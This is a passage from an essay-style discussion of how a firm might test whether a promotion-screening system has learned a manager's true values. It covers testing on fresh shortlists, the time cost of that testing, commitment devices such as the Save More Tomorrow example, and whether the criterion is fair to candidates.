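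The firm still has to test the system on decisions that weren't used to build it. Her old promotions are unsuitable because the system would be marked down for correcting mistakes in them. She should judge new shortlists carefully before she sees the system's picks, and the engineer should score the interview model and the promotion model on the same cases. If the interview model does just as well, the procedure has only confirmed what she said.

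The test takes a lot of her time. Suppose she judges 20 new shortlists and the two models disagree on 8. Only those 8 can show which of her values the system has learned. If the system matches her on 6 of them, the evidence is weak, since guessing between two candidates would do at least as well about one time in seven. Matching her on 30 out of 40 would be convincing, because guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand tries. But to find 40 disagreements at the same rate, she would have to judge 100 shortlists. At 15 minutes each, that takes 25 hours, or 50 if she judges them all twice to show how consistent she is. The firm must also open confidential files on people who never agreed to take part.

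The procedure can fail even if the manager gives it the time. An outsider who asks which values she stands by is another audience, so her answer may be one more espoused value. The firm can attach consequences to her answer by asking her to commit to it in advance. Ludwig and colleagues describe a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees discussed retirement with an adviser. Of these employees, 28 per cent raised their contributions at once, 56 per cent agreed to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose neither. The manager could similarly agree now that a panel will fill her next vacancy by the rule she has endorsed. If she refuses, she may doubt the rule or only distrust the panel. If she agrees, she may still be protecting her image, but she will have given up control of a hiring decision, which an interview would not require.

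The manager may also listen to all the evidence and stand by her promotions. The firm can accept that they reflect her true values and still keep those values out of the system, because the candidates have interests too. To use the criterion openly, the firm would have to tell candidates that arguing with her counts against them, and if it isn't willing to do that, its system shouldn't apply the criterion.
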